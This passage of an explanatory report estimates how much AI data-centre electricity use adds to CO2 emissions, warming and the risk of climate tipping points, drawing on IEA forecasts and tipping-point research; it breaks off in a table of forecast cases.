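# Could AI's energy use push the climate toward tipping points, and how much compute would it take?

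## What would have to be true for AI to push the climate toward a tipping point?

Companies train and run AI models on specialised processors called accelerators. They house thousands of these in data centres, which are buildings full of servers with their own power supply and cooling. This equipment runs on electricity, and much of the world's electricity still comes from coal and gas. Burning these releases carbon dioxide (CO2), the main gas behind global warming. If warming goes far enough, parts of the climate system, such as ice sheets or ocean currents, may pass a tipping point, a threshold beyond which they keep changing by themselves and are hard to restore.

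AI companies are building data centres very fast, and people disagree about what this will do to the climate. Some think the electricity demand could be decisive. Others answer that data centres produce a very small share of the world's emissions and that the power supply is getting cleaner.

Sherif Elsayed-Ali, a writer on technology policy, argued in a Project Syndicate commentary of February 2025 that governments should make sure data centres do not "push the planet past environmental tipping points before these technologies can deliver". He was writing just before a government summit on AI in Paris, and arguing with technologists who expect AI to solve the climate problem. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written of "fixing the climate", and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had said he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain it. Elsayed-Ali pointed out that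 CO2 emissions had risen 48% at Google since 2019 and 29% at Microsoft since 2020, largely because of data centres.

Elsayed-Ali's warning depends on AI's emissions coming now and its benefits coming later, or perhaps never. He supports this part well. Nobody can say when a superhuman AI will arrive, and many of the technologies for a zero-emission economy already exist but are held up by political and financial obstacles that a smarter machine would not remove. But he names no tipping point, temperature or size of build-out, so he leaves open whether the harm could be large enough to push the climate toward a tipping point.

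Computing capacity needs electricity, generating that electricity emits CO2, the CO2 warms the planet, and the warming raises the risk of tipping. For AI to push the climate toward a tipping point, each of these effects would have to be large enough.

### From chips to tonnes of CO2

An Nvidia H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom of 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, and can power about 700,000 of these chips. Newer chips do more work per watt, so electricity use grows more slowly than computing. If a company quadruples its computing while its chips become twice as efficient, its power draw doubles.

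Efficiency does not reliably hold energy demand down, though. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that seemed to need far less energy than American ones, Elsayed-Ali cited research suggesting that cheaper AI may lead people to use so much more of it that total energy consumption rises. Economists call this a rebound effect. Gigawatts are therefore a better measure of a build-out's effect on the climate than the number of chips or calculations.

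A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate of electricity use, but emissions depend on the total used over time. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 GW running all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). A terawatt (TW) is 1,000 GW, and running one all year would take 8,760 TWh, more than a quarter of all the electricity the world now generates. Real data centres run below full capacity, and at 70%, 1 GW uses about 6.1 TWh in a year. Some announced figures cover only the chips, while others cover the whole site, including cooling, so an estimate of electricity use based on a headline figure in gigawatts can easily be off by a fifth or more.

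The next conversion uses carbon intensity, the CO2 emitted per unit of electricity generated. Engineers usually quote it in grams per kilowatt-hour. Dividing by 1,000 gives million tonnes of CO2 (MtCO2) per TWh. The figures below are rounded.

| Power supply | MtCO2 per TWh | MtCO2 from 1 GW running all year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0.95 | 8.3 |
| Gas, efficient modern plant | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| World average grid | 0.45 | 3.9 |
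| Wind, solar, nuclear | 0 at the plant | 0 at the plant |

The world's power stations emit about 14 billion tonnes of CO2 (GtCO2) a year and generate about 31,000 TWh, which gives the average-grid figure. It is close to the figure for gas because coal, which emits more than gas, and clean power, which emits less, roughly balance out. The simple gas turbines that some developers install at the data centre itself emit more than the table's efficient plant, at 0.5 MtCO2 per TWh or more. Clean power also has a footprint from mining, manufacturing and construction. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gave median figures of about 0.01 MtCO2 per TWh for onshore wind and nuclear and about 0.05 for large solar farms, counting other greenhouse gases as their CO2 equivalent. These are still a tenth or less of the figure for gas.

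The same building can be responsible for 8 million tonnes of emissions a year or almost none, and its power supply affects the total more than anything that happens inside it.

Choosing the right intensity for a particular data centre is harder than the table suggests. Suppose a grid gets half its electricity from nuclear plants and half from gas, giving it an average intensity of 0.2. The nuclear plants already run as hard as they can, so the gas plants burn more fuel to supply a new data centre, and the extra electricity has an intensity of 0.4. The tipping claim depends on these marginal emissions, the ones caused by the extra demand. Company reports often show neither figure. Elsayed-Ali complains that the large technology firms obscure what their electricity emits by using renewable energy certificates, which let a buyer claim clean generation that took place elsewhere. He wants the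 law to make them report by location.

### Why warming follows the running total

Global temperature rises by nearly the same amount for each additional tonne of CO2, wherever and whenever it is emitted. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put this warming, called the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE), at 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean at least a two-in-three chance.

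The ratio stays nearly constant because several effects happen to offset one another. Each extra tonne of CO2 in the air traps less heat than the one before, because the CO2 already there absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best. The standard approximation is F = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀), where F is the extra heating in watts per square metre, C is the CO2 concentration and C₀ is its pre-industrial level. The Global Carbon Project, in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), expects a concentration of 427.7 parts per million this year, 54% above the pre-industrial level. By this formula, that rise of about 150 parts per million adds 2.3 watts per square metre, and another rise of the same size would add only 1.6.

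On its own, this would make later tonnes less harmful than earlier ones. But land and ocean, which have absorbed about half of what people have emitted, take up a smaller fraction as total emissions grow, so more of each later tonne stays in the air. After emissions stop, the oceans keep warming, which raises the surface temperature, but they also keep absorbing CO2, which lowers it. These effects balance, so the temperature stays roughly level for decades.

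If data centres add 10 GtCO2 in the 2030s and AI then helps the world cut emissions in the 2040s, the cuts will slow or stop further warming but will not undo the warming from those 10 Gt. Only removing CO2 from the air would do that, and the Global Carbon Project estimates that new removal technologies currently offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions each year. This supports Elsayed-Ali's argument. But warming depends on total emissions, so a few years of dirty power during a construction boom would do limited damage if the supply then became clean, which weakens his argument.

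Methane does not follow the rule because it warms strongly and then breaks down within a couple of decades. It leaks from gas wells and pipelines, so the table's figure makes gas look somewhat less harmful to the climate than it is.

Putting the steps together, for a build-out running all year:

warming in °C = GW × 8.76 × carbon intensity × years × 0.00000045

The last number is 0.45°C divided by a million, because 1,000 GtCO2 is a million MtCO2. Running one gigawatt on efficient gas for a year emits 3.5 MtCO2, which causes about 1.6 millionths of a degree of warming. For AI to cause significant warming, the other terms in the formula would together have to be very large.

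### The world that AI is adding to

The Global Carbon Project projects 38.2 GtCO2 of fossil fuel emissions in 2026. Land-use change, mostly deforestation, adds 5.1, bringing the total to 43.3 GtCO2, up from 42.8 the year before. At the IPCC's central estimate of warming per tonne of CO2, that would cause just under 0.02°C of warming. Fossil emissions are falling by 0.4%, but part of the fall is a response to the oil shock that followed the conflict in Iran. Glen Peters, one of the project's researchers, warns that one year's drop is not a peak unless structural change is driving it.

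The remaining carbon budget, the CO2 that people can still emit before warming reaches 1.5°C, is 150 GtCO2, or less than four years of emissions at the current rate. AI has almost no bearing on whether the world exceeds it. Even if data centres of every kind were already using the 1,000 TWh a year that forecasters expect for 2030, on today's average grid they would emit about 0.45 GtCO2 a year, or 1% of global CO2 emissions. By the time the budget ran out, they would have used about two weeks' worth of it.

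The world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to the World Energy Outlook 2026, as reported by Evans (2026) for the climate news site Carbon Brief. The outlook is the yearly flagship report of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Its most ambitious scenario brings warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, but only after decades of overshoot that reach 1.7°C. *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), by the Energy Transitions Commission, a group that studies how to cut energy emissions, similarly projects about 2.5°C on current trajectories.

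These paths already include a good deal of AI. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) summarises the IEA's outlook, which expects data centres to use about 1,000 TWh a year by the end of the decade, double the current level, and their emissions to rise by 70%. This implies that emissions per unit of electricity fall by about 15%. Gas is expected to supply around 60% of data-centre electricity in the United States by 2030, coal nearly half of the supply to AI data centres in China, and renewables around 70% of the supply in the European Union.

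Kitson does not name the scenario behind these numbers, so they may not match the 2.4°C path exactly. But they come from the same outlook, and the IEA probably includes its own data-centre forecast in its projections of electricity demand. Most likely, then, the 2.4°C already accounts for a doubling by 2030, and AI would add further warming only to the extent that it grows faster, uses dirtier electricity or keeps growing longer than the IEA assumes. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA judges that bottlenecks make a faster near-term surge less likely, but that demand could be higher after 2030 if suppliers of chips and power equipment catch up.

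AI's emissions would push the planet past a tipping threshold only if that threshold lies between the warming that would occur without AI and the warming that occurs with it. If an ice sheet tips at 1.6°C and the world is heading for 2.4°C anyway, AI's emissions may make it tip sooner, but it would tip without them. Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are, but the chance that one lies between the two levels of warming depends mostly on how far apart they are.

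### Routes around the chain

AI could also affect the climate in ways other than through emissions from its own electricity use. If it makes the economy grow much faster, people will produce, travel and consume more, and some of that will burn fossil fuels. It could cut emissions in other industries by running power grids or designing batteries better, or raise them by making oil and gas cheaper to find. And all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, so enough of them would warm the planet slightly even on carbon-free power.

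None of these acts through the carbon intensity of a data centre's power supply, so a calculation that counts only data-centre emissions will miss them, whether they increase or reduce warming.

### What it means to matter

People who argue about whether AI matters to the climate often mean different things. They may mean its effect on annual emissions, on global temperature, or on the chance that some part of the climate system tips.

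Annual emissions are the easiest measure for AI to change. The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, or about 150 MtCO2. Roughly 40 GW of new data centres, running all year on the world's average electricity mix, would cancel that fall. This is a serious problem for a government trying to cut its emissions.

The same 40 GW would warm the planet by about 0.00007°C a year, or less than 0.002°C after 25 years, which is too little to measure. AI can therefore wipe out a year's progress on emissions without making a detectable difference to temperature.

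Tipping risk depends on temperature, so a small amount of extra warming adds a small amount of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5°C and 3°C, and that the world is heading for somewhere in that range. An extra 0.01°C would then raise the chance of crossing it by about two-thirds of a percentage point. Running the 40 GW for 25 years would raise it by about a tenth of a point. To add ten points, AI would have to warm the planet by 0.15°C.

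## How near are climate tipping points, and how much does a little extra warming matter?

Scientists have identified more than a dozen parts of the climate system that may have a tipping point, and they understand some of them far better than others. Several thresholds probably lie between today's warming and the level the world is heading for. At least one system, warm-water coral reefs, has probably tipped already.

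### How a system tips

Feedbacks are common in the climate, and most of them never cause tipping. Suppose warming melts some sea ice, and the darker water underneath absorbs enough extra sunlight to melt another 30% as much. That extra melting causes a further round 30% as large, and so on, until the total settles at about 1.4 times the original loss. If each round melted at least as much ice as the one before, the melting would continue until the ice ran out.

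Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, use the term "tipping point" only where a change has large effects and, beyond some level of warming, a feedback becomes strong enough to keep it going by itself. They leave Arctic summer sea ice off their list because, although it is shrinking fast, the shrinking would stop if the warming stopped.

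The Greenland ice sheet is about 3 km thick in the middle, so much of its surface sits in cold, high air. As the surface melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Beyond a certain level of warming, this feedback keeps shrinking the ice sheet even if the temperature stops rising. Cooling the planet back to the threshold would not restore it, because ice spreads over the whole of Greenland only when the world is less than about 0.5°C warmer than in preindustrial times. The ice sheet can therefore survive in a climate too warm for it to form, an effect called hysteresis.

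West Antarctica is vulnerable in a different way because much of its ice rests on bedrock below sea level, and in places the bed slopes downward inland. When warm seawater melts the edge of the ice in these places, the line where the ice starts to float moves inland into deeper water. The ice there is thicker and flows out to sea faster, which makes the line retreat further. At Thwaites Glacier, this line was about 30 km from an underwater ridge in 2022 and was retreating by about 1 km a year. Armstrong McKay and colleagues think the glacier's eventual collapse may already be inevitable.

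The AMOC carries warm, salty water north through the Atlantic, where the water loses heat to the air, becomes dense enough to sink and returns south at depth. The current helps keep itself going because it brings the salt that helps the water sink. Global warming makes the northern surface water lighter by heating it and by adding rain and meltwater. If the current slows, less salt arrives, the water gets lighter still, and the current may weaken until it nearly stops. A collapse would cool parts of the North Atlantic region by 4 to 10°C and weaken the monsoons in Africa and Asia.

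### Where the thresholds lie

Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed research on past climates, present observations and computer models, then used their judgement to give a best estimate and a range for the warming at which each system would tip. Of the 16 systems they list, nine help regulate the global climate, and seven matter mainly to one region or to the people who depend on them.

Some of the same scientists helped write the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025), which revised several of the estimates. The figures in the last column below come from the report's risk chapter, Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*. All temperatures are warming above the pre-industrial level.

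| System | Best estimate in 2022 (range) | Time to tip fully | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1.0–2.0) | about 10 years | 1.2°C, already passed |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | around 1.5°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | around 1.5°C |
| Abrupt thaw of frozen ground (permafrost) | 1.5°C (1.0–2.3) | 200 years (100–300) | around 1.5°C |
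| Deep mixing in the Labrador Sea | 1.8°C (1.1–3.8) | 10 years (5–50) | around 1.5°C |
| Mountain glaciers | 2.0°C (1.5–3.0) | 200 years (50–1,000) | around 2.0°C |
| East Antarctic ice below sea level | 3.0°C (2.0–6.0) | 2,000 years (500–10,000) | none given |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2.0–6.0) | 100 years (50–200) | at risk below 2°C, with deforestation |
| AMOC | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years (15–300) | around 2.0°C |
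| Southern edge of the northern forests | 4.0°C (1.4–5.0) | 100 years (50 or more) | around 2.0°C |
| Large-scale collapse of permafrost | 4.0°C (3.0–6.0) | 50 years (10–300) | none given |

Armstrong McKay and colleagues call a system's tipping "possible" when warming passes the bottom of its estimated threshold range and "likely" when it passes the best estimate. By their 2022 figures, the 2.4°C of warming that the world is heading for would make tipping likely for seven of the 16 systems and possible for six more. The ranges for the other three, including the main East Antarctic ice sheet, start above 2.4°C.

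The evidence for these numbers is uneven. Three modelling studies put Greenland's threshold at about 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7°C, and a fourth found no clear threshold. But most of Greenland's ice probably melted during a long warm period about 400,000 years ago, when the world was more than 1.5°C warmer than in preindustrial times. Only two models, both from an older generation, showed the AMOC collapsing, one at 1.4 to 1.9°C and the other at 2.2 to 2.5°C. The rest showed a gradual decline. Climate models also tend to make the AMOC more stable than observations suggest. Armstrong McKay and colleagues therefore had low confidence in their 4°C figure.

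Estimates of how much warming would trigger tipping points have mostly fallen. A 2008 study put the threshold for the West Antarctic ice sheet at 3.5 to 5.5°C, and by 2022 the range was 1 to 3°C. The likely threshold for the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) fell from 4°C to about 2°C in three years. Global Tipping Points warns that there are too few models and observations to know how likely the AMOC is to tip, which is hard to reconcile with naming a likely threshold.

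Alinaghi, Drijfhout and colleagues (2026), in *State transitions in land-vegetation systems emerge at Paris Agreement warming levels*, used software to search the output of 54 climate models for large changes on land, without relying on expert judgement about where to look. The software flagged changes that were abrupt or too large for outside warming alone to explain. It found 47 cases in nine groups, and most of the groups began at 2°C of warming or less. The Amazon forest dies back in some models and grows greener in others, but the greening appears only in models that use a fixed map of vegetation, which makes the dieback harder to dismiss. A large regional change in a model is still weaker evidence than a demonstrated threshold, because the change may reverse when the warming does.

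Coral reefs are the clearest case. When the water gets too warm, corals expel the algae that live inside them and feed them, and many then die. The worst bleaching on record ran from 2023 to 2025. The 2025 report's central estimate of the threshold is 1.2°C, below the present warming of about 1.4°C. The report projects that extensive reefs will disappear unless the warming reverses, although small refuges may survive, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *World reaches first climate tipping point* (2025). Nearly a billion people depend on these reefs. AI's future emissions can't be what tips them, but they could make recovery harder and threaten the refuges.

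### Why one hot month is not a threshold

The times in the table measure how long a change takes once it has started. An ice sheet can cross its threshold this century and take thousands of years to melt, so people may not know for decades that it has crossed. Further warming still matters after that because it can speed up the melting. Greenland's ice would probably take about 10,000 years to disappear, but could disappear in about 1,000 if the temperature rose far enough above the threshold.

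According to news reports, November 2026 was more than 2°C above the pre-industrial average, during a strong El Niño. In an El Niño, the tropical Pacific releases stored heat into the air, which raises the global temperature for about a year. The temperature then drops back toward the long-term level.

The thresholds in the table refer to that long-term level, averaged over many years, so a single month above 2°C does not put the world past the 2°C entries. Such a month hardly affects an ice sheet that takes centuries to respond, but a hot spell can do lasting damage to living systems. Corals can bleach within weeks, and El Niño has already brought the Amazon two years of intense drought. The danger to reefs and forests during an El Niño comes from the heat and drought in those places, whether or not the global average passes 2°C.

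### How likely is tipping on the present path?

Möller, Högner and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, modelled four systems: the two ice sheets, the AMOC and the Amazon. Each follows the same simple equation:

dx/dt = (x − x³ + 0.385 × T/Tc + effects of the other systems) ÷ τ

Here x describes the state of the system, from about −1 when it is intact to about +1 when it has tipped. T is the current warming, Tc is the threshold, and τ sets how fast the system changes. While T is well below Tc, x rests near −1. When T reaches Tc, that resting point disappears and x moves toward +1. In this equation, a tipped system would recover only if the planet cooled as far below its pre-industrial temperature as the threshold is above it. Evidence for Greenland suggests that recovery would take less cooling than this, so the model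 is a better guide to the risk of tipping than to the chance of recovery.

Nobody knows the true values of Tc, τ or the links between the systems, so Möller and colleagues ran the model with 11,000 combinations of plausible values for each temperature path, about a million runs in all. They counted a run as tipped if at least one system had passed x = 0.

In a scenario where the world follows its 2020 policies until 2100 and warming peaks at 3.3°C before returning to 1.5°C, the chance that at least one system tips by 2300 is 45% (range 23–71%). If countries instead keep to their 2020 pledges until 2100, warming peaks at 2.7°C and the risk is 30% (10–56%). A path that peaked at 2.4°C would carry a somewhat lower risk, provided the temperature then fell as it does in these scenarios.

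These risks come mostly from the AMOC and the Amazon, because ice sheets respond so slowly that they tip by 2300 in no more than about a tenth of runs. But Möller and colleagues took their thresholds from Armstrong McKay and colleagues, who had low confidence in those for the AMOC and the Amazon. If the Amazon's threshold is really well above 3.5°C, much of the 45% risk disappears. If the AMOC's is near 2°C, the figure in the 2025 report, the true risk is higher. Möller and colleagues consider their figures conservative, partly because their model omits the carbon that dying forest or thawing ground would release.

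*High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies* (Deutloff, Held and Lenton, 2025) covers all 16 systems. It compares 5,000 randomly drawn sets of thresholds and climate responses with the warming that a simple climate model produced. In a middle-of-the-road scenario that reaches 2.8°C by 2100, the average chance of a system passing its threshold was 62%, so about ten of the 16 would be expected to pass theirs. Nine systems had a better than even chance.

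That 62% is their most cautious estimate, since it counts a threshold as passed only if the average temperature between 2400 and 2500 is above it. The figure therefore describes the climate after centuries of further warming, not in 2100. Deutloff and colleagues give both ice sheets a more than 90% chance of tipping, whereas Möller and colleagues give each less than an 11% chance by 2300. The two results are compatible because Deutloff and colleagues count a system as soon as it is committed to change, while Möller and colleagues count it only once it has largely changed.

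Deutloff and colleagues also tested whether carbon released by Amazon dieback and thawing permafrost could warm the planet enough to tip other systems. In the same scenario, the median extra warming from this carbon peaked at 0.22°C in 2300, and the average chance of tipping rose by only 3 percentage points. So a little extra warming from AI is unlikely to start a runaway chain of emissions, although in the worst 5% of cases the carbon added more than 0.9°C.

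### Overshoot and cascades

Passing a threshold for a short time may do no harm. For a single system, a simple rule gives the limit:

σ × M × D² < 16

M is how far the system goes past its threshold, D is how long it stays there, and σ is a constant that is higher for systems that respond quickly. Because D is squared, staying past the threshold twice as long is as dangerous as going four times as far past it.

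Under this rule, a small increase in the peak has a disproportionately large effect. If AI's emissions raise the peak while the temperature rises and falls at the same speed as before, the overshoot's duration D grows in proportion to its height M, so M × D² grows with the cube of M. In the IEA's most ambitious scenario, warming peaks 0.2°C above 1.5°C. For a system with a threshold at 1.5°C, an extra 0.01°C would make the overshoot 5% higher and raise M × D² by about 16%. That would tip the system only if it was already close to its limit.

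*Global warming overshoots increase risks of climate tipping cascades in a network model* (2023), led by Nico Wunderling, who also worked on the Möller study, used a similar model. It found that a temporary overshoot could raise tipping risk by up to 72% compared with no overshoot, even if the temperature later settled within the Paris Agreement's 1.5 to 2°C range. High risks were avoided only if the overshoot was small and the final temperature was no higher than today's.

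The "cascades" in that title are cases where one system tips another. Melting ice freshens the North Atlantic, which could weaken the AMOC. A weaker AMOC could reduce rainfall over parts of the Amazon, and a dying forest would release carbon and add to the warming. In earlier runs of the model, Wunderling and colleagues found that the ice sheets often started these chains and the AMOC passed them on. Global Tipping Points reviewed 20 such links, 45% of which involve the AMOC, and classed most as destabilising. Some links are stabilising. For example, an AMOC collapse would cool Greenland and might save its ice.

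The strength of the links is largely guesswork. Möller and colleagues took their estimates from a 2009 survey of experts and ran the model with overall strengths from zero to the largest they thought plausible. Timing matters too, because an ice sheet in Greenland that melts over 10,000 years releases fresh water more slowly, and so disturbs the AMOC much less, than one that melts over 1,000. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extends the overshoot rule to pairs of systems like these, in which a slow one temporarily pushes a fast one past its threshold. It shows that the fast system can survive if the push is weak or brief enough. The paper describes individual tipping as generally considered unlikely and cascades as even less likely, but alarming because of their consequences.

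### The speed of warming

A system can tip without crossing a fixed threshold. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how random fluctuations can push a system into a new state, and how conditions can change too quickly for a system to keep up. The AMOC may be vulnerable to such rapid change.

van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, raised CO2 at different speeds in a detailed climate model, up to about four times the pre-industrial level. When the concentration rose by 0.5 parts per million (ppm) a year, the AMOC was still running at 5.5°C of warming. At 2.5 and 5 ppm a year it began to collapse at about 2°C. From 2015 to 2025 the real concentration rose by 2.6 ppm a year.

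With slow warming, heat has time to spread downward, so the surface and the deep ocean become lighter at about the same pace and surface water can still sink. More water also evaporates from the Atlantic, and sea ice retreats, which leaves the ocean saltier. "Under faster warming, the ocean simply can't keep up," Henk Dijkstra said in Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*. The surface becomes lighter much sooner than the water below, and the sinking stops.

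The result comes from one model, in which van Westen and colleagues added a large, constant flow of fresh water to the North Atlantic to correct for the model's excessive stability. With a smaller flow, the AMOC survived a medium-emissions scenario in which it otherwise collapsed. The experiment shows that speed can decide the outcome, but the speed at which the real AMOC would fail is still unknown.

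If they are right, a fast rise in emissions is dangerous even if the world later stops at the same total. A few years of dirty power during an AI construction boom could therefore matter, but the boom would have to be huge to make CO2 build up much faster. One ppm of CO2 in the air weighs about 7.8 Gt, and about half of what people emit stays there, so raising the present rate of increase by a tenth would take about 4 GtCO2 a year. That is what 1,000 GW running all year on the world's average power mix would emit.

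The experiment also gives little reason to think that raising CO2 slightly faster than today would make matters much worse. Doubling the rate from 2.5 to 5 ppm a year hardly changed the temperature at which the collapse began, although the model reached it sooner. The model's critical rate is between 0.5 and 2.5 ppm a year, below today's rate. AI's emissions would do the most harm here by keeping the world above the critical rate for longer.

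### What a little extra warming adds

The earlier illustration placed one threshold somewhere between 1.5 and 3°C, a narrower range than most of the systems in the table have. If the range is 3°C wide instead, each bit of warming adds half as much risk. An extra 0.1°C then adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of crossing the threshold. An extra 0.004°C, roughly what 90 GW would cause in 25 years on the world's average power mix, adds about 0.1 percentage points, or 1 chance in 750.

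Möller and colleagues' detailed model gives similar numbers. Each extra 0.1°C of peak warming adds 1 to 1.5 percentage points to the chance that at least one of their four systems tips by 2300 if the peak is below 2°C, and more than 3 points if it is above 2.5°C. The Amazon causes most of the increase, because its threshold range starts at 2°C. The same amount of warming from AI would therefore add about twice as much risk, or more, in a world that is already failing to control its emissions.

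But counting only one threshold understates the risk, because the ranges for six of the planet-wide systems in the table include 2.4°C: the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, the East Antarctic ice below sea level, the Labrador Sea, the Amazon and the AMOC. If each threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in its 2022 range, an extra 0.1°C adds between 1.5 and 5 percentage points to each system's chance of tipping. These add up to about 20 points, so on average one more system would tip for every 0.5°C of extra warming. An extra 0.004°C would add about 0.8 percentage points in total. This is higher than Möller and colleagues' figure mainly because it counts every system separately and includes ice that would take thousands of years to melt.

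The global temperature varies by a tenth of a degree or more from year to year, but those variations come on top of the long-term warming, so an extra 0.004°C raises warm and cool years alike. Any tonne of CO2 could be the one that pushes the climate past a tipping point, but the odds are hundreds to one against an addition of this size doing so.

The smooth increase in risk reflects our uncertainty about where the thresholds are. If the world would otherwise stop warming at 2.4°C, an extra 0.004°C would tip the AMOC if its threshold is 2.401°C, but not if it is 3°C. Better knowledge of the thresholds could greatly raise or lower our estimate of AI's contribution to the risk, even if its emissions stayed the same.

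The calculation also fails where a system has already passed its threshold, as the reefs probably have, or where speed matters more than the final temperature. It leaves out ordinary climate damage, such as worse heatwaves and heavier rain, which grows with every bit of warming whether or not anything tips. According to Alinaghi and colleagues, some critics worry that the focus on thresholds encourages people to be passive about this damage.

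### How bad would it be?

The risk from AI's emissions depends on how much harm crossing a tipping point would do as well as how likely it is, and scientists disagree strongly about the harm. The University of Exeter report says humanity faces "a potentially catastrophic, irreversible outcome". According to the report, an AMOC collapse would bring severe winters to northwest Europe and undermine food and water supplies worldwide, and the loss of the ice sheets would raise the sea by several metres and affect hundreds of millions of people.

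Luke Kemp and colleagues went further in *Climate Endgame* (2022), arguing that researchers had dangerously neglected the worst cases, including the collapse of societies worldwide and even human extinction. Even if warming did not cause these directly, it could set off famine, conflict and disease that worsen one another in a world with nuclear weapons. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population within years or decades, and called for a research programme on whether climate change could cause one. Two of them, Timothy Lenton and Johan Rockström, also worked on the 2022 threshold estimates.

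Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022) that researchers had, if anything, paid too much attention to extreme futures, because many studies relied on scenarios with far higher emissions than now seem plausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that severe warming was still possible even with moderate emissions, since the climate might respond more strongly than expected.

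Burgess and colleagues make a good point that the world is heading for about 2.4°C, and that we can learn little about that outcome from studies that assume 4 or 5°C. But there is still a risk of tipping, because many of the thresholds in the table are below 3°C, and that doesn't depend on high-emission scenarios. Kemp and colleagues' argument is weakest in the step from physical change to the collapse of societies. They offered plausible routes and asked for research on them, but didn't estimate how likely any of them was. Some of the damage would also be slow. Several metres of sea-level rise over many centuries would force whole cities to move, but people would have far more time to adapt than if the AMOC collapsed over 50 years.

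The harm could be large even without a global catastrophe. According to the University of Exeter report, dieback of the Amazon would affect more than 100 million people. If warming too small to measure adds a 1-in-750 chance of dieback, that is equivalent, on average, to more than 130,000 people affected.

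## How much electricity and carbon does AI account for now, and what is forecast to 2035?

Data centres of every kind used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). That was 17% more than in 2024. Electricity use grew by 50% at AI-focused data centres and by 3% worldwide. All data centres together used 1.7% of the world's 28,600 TWh, a total from the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026).

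The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. The World Energy Outlook has since put the figure at about 1,000 TWh. Data-centre emissions would reach about 350 MtCO2 in 2035, twice their 2024 level. The IEA expects that to be about 2% of the power sector's emissions in 2035, and it equals 2.5% of the sector's emissions today.

Data centres would nearly triple their electricity use over the same period, so the IEA is assuming that their power gets cleaner. Its figures imply that carbon intensity falls by a third, from 0.43 to 0.29 MtCO2 per TWh. With the 2024 power mix, the same data centres would emit about 520 Mt of CO2 in 2035.

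Under the IEA forecast, data centres would emit roughly 3 GtCO2 in total between 2026 and 2035, which would warm the planet by about 0.0014°C. If a tipping threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a 3°C range, that warming adds about a 1 in 2,000 chance of crossing it. If the forecast is roughly right, AI's power use can't be decisive for the climate by 2035. It could be decisive only if the forecast is far too low or growth continues long after 2035.

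### How the IEA builds its figures

Few governments require data centres to report their electricity use, so every global figure is an estimate, as Gabbatiss (2025) notes in *AI*, a set of charts for Carbon Brief.

The IEA counts machines instead, using a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California developed over two decades. Market research firms estimate how many servers manufacturers ship each year. From those shipments and the typical lifetime of a server, the IEA works out how many are running, and then estimates how much power each kind draws on average:

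power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

Idle power is what the server draws when it is doing no work, and utilisation is the share of its capacity in use. The IEA adds the electricity used by storage drives and network equipment, then multiplies the total by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the whole building's electricity use divided by that of the computing equipment. Multiplying by the PUE accounts for cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply.

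A server that draws 2 kW when idle and 10 kW at full load would average 6.8 kW at 60% utilisation. In an efficient building with a PUE of 1.2, it would account for about 8.2 kW, or 71 megawatt-hours a year, so 14,000 of these servers would use about 1 TWh a year.

The actual average PUE was 1.38 in 2025. It ranged from 1.13 at the huge sites of companies such as Google and Amazon to 1.89 in ordinary businesses' own server rooms. The IEA expects the average to fall to 1.21 by 2035, which would save about 170 TWh a year compared with today's ratio.

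Data centres had 114 GW of installed capacity in 2025, including cooling, but on average they drew only 48% of it. Each gigawatt of capacity therefore used about 4.2 TWh in the year, compared with 6.1 TWh if it had run at 70%. Multiplying announced gigawatts by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about twice the electricity that a typical data centre uses, though sites that train AI models around the clock may use a larger share of their capacity than average.

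Counting servers is a sensible way to forecast electricity use for the next few years. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so analysts can see roughly how many are coming, and that supply limits how much electricity the servers can use. One weakness is that the IEA applies US estimates of utilisation and server lifetime worldwide. If the average load were 58% of capacity instead of 48%, data centres would have used about 100 TWh more in 2025. Another weakness is that shipment forecasts cover only about five years, so the figures for 2035, which the IEA calls exploratory, depend much more on its own assumptions.

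### The range of forecasts

The IEA has four cases. It first published them in 2025, and the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* describes that earlier version.

| Case | What the IEA assumes | TWh in 2030 | TWh in 2035 | 2035 figure in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | AI spreads faster and supply bottlenecks ease | 1,008 | 1,637 | just over 1,700 |
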